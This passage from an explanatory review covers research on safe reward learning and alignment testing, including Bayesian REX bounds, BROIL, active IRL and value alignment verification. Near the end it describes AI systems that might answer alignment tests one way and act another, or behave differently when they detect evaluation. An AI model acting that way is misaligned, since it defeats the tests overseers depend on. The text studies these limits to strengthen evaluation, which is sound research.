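More feedback corrected both errors. The researchers added one game played by the best Breakout policy, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them. The best policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding a single ranked stretch of idling lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. The method is therefore useful for finding behaviour that a person should review, but it still depends on that person judging the behaviour correctly.

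Other tests in the paper's appendix were mixed too. An early version of Bayesian REX produced a Beam Rider policy that dodged left and right between the enemies' lines of fire and scored almost nothing. Over a fixed 2,000 steps, the bound correctly ranked this policy below two that actually played the game. But the bound also ranked a policy trained on the learned reward (score 649) above one trained on the true score (2,135). A policy that optimises a learned reward will naturally look good under similar rewards.

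The researchers also tried a simpler way to measure uncertainty, training five T-REX networks separately and comparing their predictions. In all five games, this ensemble's performance bound was lower for the idle policy than for any of the four saved agents, which was not true of Bayesian REX. However, the ensemble ranked the weakest saved agent above the strongest in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest.

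None of these tests shows whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time. The predicted returns come from rescaled weights on abstract features and are not in units of game score, so only the predicted ranking of the policies can be compared with the true one. The 2017 grid experiments could check how often the bounds held because the true and inferred rewards used the same features and scale. Brown and colleagues say the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly, and the preferences are accurate. The first condition is the hardest to check, and causal confusion in learned rewards gives reason to doubt it. The researchers list detecting a missing feature as future work.

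### Acting cautiously: BROIL

A bound evaluates a policy that somebody has already trained. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to choose the policy in the first place. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

The performance measure ψ is usually the policy's return under reward R. The first term is the average of ψ over the posterior. The second, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over the worst cases, which are the worst 5% when α = 0.95. The user sets λ between 0, to optimize only CVaR, and 1, to optimize only the average.

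The researchers chose CVaR over ordinary value at risk partly because value at risk marks where the worst 5% of outcomes begins but does not measure how bad outcomes get beyond that point. Optimising a policy for value at risk is also computationally intractable in general. With CVaR, BROIL's objective becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. On a laptop, BROIL handled problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

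For the dishwasher robot, the fast run has an average return of 3.2 and a CVaR of −12, while the careful run returns 2 in every case. The fast run therefore scores higher only if 3.2λ − 12(1 − λ) > 2, which requires λ above about 0.92.

The paper's first example is a factory that must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Waiting costs little on average but carries a small risk of very high costs, and that risk grows as the parts age. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduce the worst losses while lowering the average return only a little.

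In the second example, a robot sees one demonstration that avoids red cells but doesn't show how bad they are. BROIL achieved better average return and CVaR than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that prepares for the worst possible reward. This advantage is partly built into the comparison, which used the same posterior that BROIL optimises.

The example also shows that what counts as cautious depends on the performance measure ψ. If ψ is the return, the most cautious policy crosses one red cell, because a long detour over white cells might also give a low return. If ψ is the return minus the demonstrator's return, the most cautious policy avoids all red cells, as the demonstrator did. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match human intuitions about safe behaviour.

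The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its version, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the runs under every sampled reward, and adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the rewards under which it does worst.

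Brown and his colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that collects trash from a white floor with grey borders it should avoid. Three human preferences left it unclear whether being on the white floor was good in itself. A policy trained on the average reward from Bayesian REX picked up only 1.6 pieces per run, since it could earn reward just by staying on white. PG-BROIL picked up 8.4 pieces and almost never entered the grey area. Some sampled rewards penalised the white floor, so staying there was a risky way to earn a return. PG-BROIL's result is for the best setting of λ, which required knowing the true task to find. Training also became unstable when λ was close to 0.

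### Asking for help and knowing when to stop

A robot can also use the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot compute the 95th percentile of its loss from each possible starting state. It requests a demonstration from the state where this value is highest, updates the posterior, and repeats until the highest value falls below a threshold.

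The risk-aware method differs from asking wherever the robot is most uncertain. In one grid, an earlier method asked two questions about states next to blue cells of unknown value. The robot had to cross blue cells from those states, so the second answer could not improve its policy. The risk-aware method asked its second question about a yellow cell that the robot could avoid.

The researchers also tried a version in which a person marks the good and bad parts of a robot's run. The risk-aware method took 0.01 seconds to choose a run, against 866 seconds for an earlier method by Cui and Niekum that looks for the most informative one. The slower method gained more information from each answer. The risk-aware method was only slightly better than random questions on the test grids, because nearly any question was informative there. Its advantage was much larger where informative states were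 rare.

ThriftyDAgger (2021), by Ryan Hoque, Brown, Goldberg and others, applies a similar idea to robots that imitate actions directly. The robot hands control to a person when a state is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, with a limit on how often it may interrupt them.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the stopping rule into a separate method. They divide the robot's loss by the loss of a random policy, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The user picks a threshold, and the robot stops asking for demonstrations when its 95% bound on this ratio falls below that threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, a theoretical guarantee derived from Abbeel and Ng's work would require 180,451 demonstrations.

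Eleven people taught a simulated robot two tasks, with the threshold set at 0.3. The robot needed demonstrations in 22% of states for grid navigation and 25% for driving. With two simpler rules for when to stop, it needed them in 45% to 69% of states. One rule stopped when the robot's policy had not changed for three demonstrations, and the other when the policy correctly predicted demonstrations set aside for testing. People rated the policies learned with the threshold 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 for the simpler rules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

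The participants made mistakes in 14% of their navigation demonstrations and 8% of their driving ones. In a separate simulation, the robot wrongly declared itself ready less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were flawed. The method assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same features. It also relies on standard Bayesian IRL, so it requires the heavy computation that Bayesian REX was designed to avoid.

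Niekum's group has since worked on high-confidence guarantees for language models, without Brown. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Yaswanth Chittepu, Niekum and others learn separate measures of helpfulness and harm from human preferences. They train the model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on harm, and run a statistical safety test before accepting it.

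## Testing whether an agent's values match a human's

Performance bounds help the person training a robot, but someone who has to approve a finished robot needs to know whether its policy is acceptable. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown and joint lead author Jordan Schneider, with co-authors Dragan and Niekum, set out to design a "driver's test", a small set of questions, written once, that a person can put to any robot.

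### What the test has to establish

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s under the human's reward function, and let V^π(s) be the return the robot's policy π earns from there, also under the human's reward. The policy is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Exact alignment means ε = 0. The definition covers every state, including those the robot rarely visits. It concerns only what the robot does, so a robot with a very different reward function still counts as aligned if it acts well by the human's standards.

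A test can pass a misaligned robot (a false positive) or fail an aligned one (a false negative). Brown and Schneider's team look for the smallest set of questions that keeps both error rates below chosen limits.

Checking whether a robot's values match a human's is easier than learning the robot's reward. Similarly, finding a number someone has picked between 1 and 1,000 takes up to ten yes-or-no questions, but checking whether it is 617 takes one. A reward-learning method also tailors each question to one robot's earlier answers, whereas the same alignment test works for all robots.

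### Why consistent rewards are not enough

To verify alignment, a tester needs to check that every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's. Checking only that the human's best policy is optimal under the robot's reward is not enough. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 how to describe all the rewards that meet this weaker condition. The all-zero reward is one of them, and a robot with that reward might do anything. Other rewards meet the condition only through a tie, where the human's policy is one of several that are optimal for the robot and some of the others are bad.

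Brown and colleagues enforce this with feature counts. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature counts when an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the human's optimal policy. For each state, the tester takes every optimal action a and every worse action b, and computes

Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)

These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ. A robot with reward weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is greater than zero. The weights that pass make up the aligned reward polytope.

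In this simplified example, each row compares single squares of a grid rather than whole futures. The features, in order, are goal, plain and water. The human prefers the goal to the plain and the plain to the water.

| Robot's weights | Goal against plain: (1, −1, 0) | Plain against water: (0, 1, −1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | Fail |

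The third robot would stay out of the water but might wander the plain forever. Both failing robots have rewards consistent with good behaviour, and they fail only because the polytope excludes ties.

The proof first shows that if every entry is positive, no departure from the human's policy does better under the robot's reward, so the human's policy is also optimal for the robot. Then, since every action the human rejects is strictly worse for the robot, none of the robot's optimal policies uses one.

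The first step can fail when the human is indifferent between two actions. Suppose one road leads home, which the human values at 2, and another leads to a fork between a beach and a lake, each worth 1. If the policy used to build Δ turns towards the beach at the fork, the only row of Δ compares home with the beach. A robot that values home at 2, the beach at 1 and the lake at 10 passes this test but drives to the lake. The proof is sound when the human has a single best action in every state.

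### What the tester can ask

The paper's first theorem covers robots that act optimally for some reward and whose reward is linear in the same k features as the human's. It gives four ways to run the test:

- **Ask for the weights.** This takes one question.
- **Ask for the rewards of individual states.** Each answer gives one linear equation in the weights, so at most k answers are enough to solve for them.
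- **Ask for expected returns.** The reward of a state equals the return from taking an action there, minus the discounted average return from the states that follow. If an action can lead to at most d different states, the tester needs at most k(d + 1) answers. With three features and four possible next states, that is 15.
- **Ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers.** Each answer shows on which side of one boundary the robot's weights lie. The number of random comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

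The logarithmic figure relies on Brown and colleagues' D-REX result about how fast comparisons rule out rewards. The figure describes how quickly the comparisons approximate the polytope, so a short list of random comparisons doesn't by itself give an exact guarantee.

Many rows of Δ are redundant. In the example above, a row comparing the goal with water would be (1, 0, −1), which is the sum of the other two rows, so any robot that passes those two will also pass this one. The researchers find such rows with linear programming and delete them. Brown lists a 2025 workshop paper, *ConeCut*, on removing redundant preferences at scale, with Purbid Bambroo and Ana Marasović as coauthors.

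### When the tester can only watch

Often the robot is a black box, meaning the tester can only put it in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment. A robot may choose its actions partly at random, so a misaligned one can act correctly in every test by luck. If it errs 1% of the time in some state, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 observations of that state without a mistake, and more observations reduce that chance but never bring it to zero.

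Finding the smallest test with an acceptable error rate is still possible in principle, but it is impractical for all but the simplest tasks. The tester would have to work out the optimal policies for a huge number of rewards, simulate each policy and then search through sets of states. The researchers instead compared three shortcuts for choosing states. In each, the robot passes if, in every chosen state, it takes an action that is optimal for the human.

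| Method | Where the tester checks the robot's action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Where the best action beats the average action by more than a set threshold | Most, and more on larger grids | Depends heavily on the threshold |
| SCOT | Along a few trajectories chosen to teach the human's reward | Fewer than critical states | Nearly perfect |
| Polytope heuristic | In the states behind the non-redundant rows of Δ | Fewest | High, with more false positives than SCOT |

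Brown and Niekum designed the algorithm SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching) to choose demonstrations. To check a robot's values, the tester hides the actions in those demonstrations and asks the robot to supply them. This test needs the most computation of the three methods.

The methods choose different tests in a small grid where a robot must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The polytope heuristic picks two states. SCOT picks a path that starts near the water and includes several states that add nothing to the test, and the critical-state method picks many states that test the same thing. When the tester can instead ask the robot to compare trajectories, two questions are enough to verify any rational robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk than swim.

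The accuracy results come from tests on random grids, using robots with 50 random rewards. The tests that ask for weights or trajectory preferences made no errors, as the theory predicts. But a robot with a random reward is often wrong in obvious ways, so these experiments do not show how well the shortcuts catch a robot that is almost right.

### A driving test built from preferences

In the most realistic case, the human cannot write down a reward function either. The researchers studied this in a driving simulator, where the robot could only say which of two trajectories it preferred. Their procedure has four steps:

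1. A program asks the human to compare pairs of trajectories and samples reward weights from the posterior.
2. It deletes repeated questions.
3. It deletes questions on which the two trajectories differ by less than ε under the average sampled reward, since an acceptable robot might answer those differently.
4. It deletes redundant questions. The robot passes if it agrees with the human on all that remain.

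With simulated humans, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly. One of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated human had answered. Accuracy improved little after the simulated human had answered 50 questions.

The researchers used a narrow definition of alignment, counting a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on all the suitable questions from a pool of over 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that six questions can replace a much longer questionnaire, but the researchers didn't check whether the robots that passed drove well.

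A pilot study with real human preferences, the researchers' own, reached a peak accuracy of 72% across the values of ε they tried. They had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled a reward as aligned if one trajectory that was optimal for it seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified" because a reward can produce one sensible driving trajectory and still be wrong in situations that trajectory never reaches.

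Questions taken from preference learning can also be too strict. Many compare two poor trajectories, and a robot that ranks them wrongly may never choose either. When the researchers added random questions and answered them with the average sampled reward, almost no candidate passed.

### One test for infinitely many environments

These tests apply to a single environment. The paper's second theorem covers every environment with the same states and human reward, even if the available actions and their effects differ. It doesn't require linear features, but the tester must be able to build artificial environments and see the robot's entire policy in each.

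The tester first rescales the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In both test environments, the robot has two options in every state except these two. It can stay there forever or take a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. A robot that values its current state at 0.6 on this scale will stay if p is below 0.6 and gamble if p is above 0.6, so its choice shows whether it values that state at more or less than p.

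The tester sets p slightly too low in the first environment, where the robot must always stay, and slightly too high in the second, where it must always gamble. The margin on each side is

ε(1 − γ) / 2

With ε = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the margin is 0.05. In a state the human values at 0.6, the robot must refuse a 55% chance of the best state and accept a 65% chance. A robot that does both values the state between 0.55 and 0.65.

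The margin comes from adding up errors over time. An error of 0.05 at every step amounts to at most 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 over a discounted future. The robot might undervalue the human's best policy by 0.5 and overvalue its own by 0.5, so it can lose at most ε = 1, out of a highest possible return of 10.

The two-environment test uses two queries, while an earlier method by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh for learning the reward needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The answer to each query in both methods is a whole policy, so with 1,000 states, the two-environment test involves nearly 2,000 separate choices.

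The test also fails some robots that meet the definition. Suppose a robot values the 0.6 state at 0.68 and every other state correctly. It turns down the 65% gamble and fails, yet the most it could lose is 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. Although the theorem allows discount factors to vary, the margin depends on the discount factor. With a margin of 0.05, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the guaranteed limit on the loss from 1 to 10, so the tester has to set the margin for the highest discount factor that matters.

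The proof also has a gap. It divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero if the robot values all states equally. Such a robot has no reason to prefer either option, so it could give all the right answers by chance and then do anything elsewhere. If it flips a coin for each choice, it passes a quarter of the time with one intermediate state and about once in a million times with ten.

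### What the tests take for granted

The guarantees assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward function. This lets the tester predict its behaviour in new states from a few answers. Policies trained by reinforcement learning are usually only approximately optimal, so a robot could report the right reward weights and still act badly. Brown and colleagues suggest the ε version of the test for agents with limited rationality and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

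The researchers call the shared linear features their biggest assumption and defend it in three ways. The features can be as complicated as necessary, and a neural network can learn them, as in Bayesian REX. Other groups have built robots that detect when their features cannot explain a person's input and ask about what is missing. Finally, a test based on imperfect features may still be useful, and the researchers think the driving pilot hints at this. The first two defenses are reasonable, though Tien and colleagues' feeding robot shows how easily a network can learn a misleading version of an important feature. The third has little support so far because it depends on the 72% result.

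The tests also assume that a robot's answers reflect how it will act. The researchers treat this as part of rationality because, in their view, a rational agent can answer questions about its own values. But a robot that can answer correctly might not do so, and it could use one system to answer questions and another to choose actions. Watching its actions avoids that problem only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

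### Tests of language models

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines this last condition for language models. He calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. The model need not be certain that it is being tested or intend to deceive anyone. A model that has merely overfitted to the style of a benchmark also qualifies.

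His theorem is that if a model can be evaluation-aware, passing a finite set of behavioural tests does not identify what the model is like in general. It only places the model in a group of policies that all behave acceptably under test and may differ elsewhere. This is a harder problem than the lucky robot in Brown's impossibility proof, because more questions make luck less likely but cannot separate two models that behave identically whenever they are tested. In Brown's framework, an evaluation-aware model has an extra feature, "this is a test", which is missing from the human's list of features.

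Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find specific failures and show how well a model withstands known kinds of pressure, but he argues that evaluators need information from inside the model to establish more than that. Brown's most efficient test, which reads off the reward weights, is an ideal case of using such information, but a language model has no short list of these weights to read.

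Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take a statistical approach in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026). They represent what people want as a large collection of separate requirements, each with its own measure of failure, examples and limit on acceptable failure. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another might cover rare hazards, so that smooth driving on empty roads cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian. They then ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones drawn from the same collection.

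They prove how much independent evaluation is enough to measure the difference. Their simplest method uses 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements and 1/ε examples of each, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, it uses 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples of each. Including an equally large check on the training requirements, the total is 70,120 examples. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples when ε is small.

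Brown's driving test needs far fewer questions, only six, because it assumes a rational agent with known linear features. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume nothing about how the system works inside, but they require evaluators to draw new requirements independently from a collection that captures what people want, and they leave open how to write such a collection. Their result also doesn't cover a model that recognises the evaluation examples and behaves differently in real use.

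### Searching for the people a robot cannot handle

Random sampling can easily miss a rare but serious failure. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023), He, Erickson and colleagues, including Brown and Dragan, searched for failures directly. They studied a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch on a person's arm, where only the person knows where the itch is. Their method, RIGID, trains simulated people to make the robot fail but penalizes them for moving unnaturally. Repeating this with different penalties gives a curve that shows how badly the robot can do at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under the curve means a more robust robot.

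Robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded almost every time with the simulated person they had trained with, but RIGID found many fairly natural human movements that made them fail. Eight new users in virtual reality, and one of the researchers, who was deliberately trying to make the robot fail, found no failures worse than those RIGID found with equally natural movements.

The team then compared training methods. Ordinary training gave an area of 0.630. Training with randomly varied human policies reduced it to 0.584, but the success rate with the usual simulated person fell from 100% to 83%. The group's 2022 method for generalization in assistive tasks, which learns a compact representation of different people's behaviour, had an area of 0.668. That is slightly worse than ordinary training, although the team writes that existing methods improved robustness. Further training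 on the failures RIGID had found reduced the area to 0.473 and kept the success rate at 100%. RIGID supplied both the training examples and the score in that comparison, which favours the retrained robot.

The measure counts movements as natural if they are similar to those of one simulated person. He and colleagues checked it with 15 people, whose judgements broadly agreed with it, but they recommend using recordings of real people in future. The measure might count the movements of a patient with a tremor or a stiff shoulder as unnatural, so a robot could score well without ever having coped with such movements.
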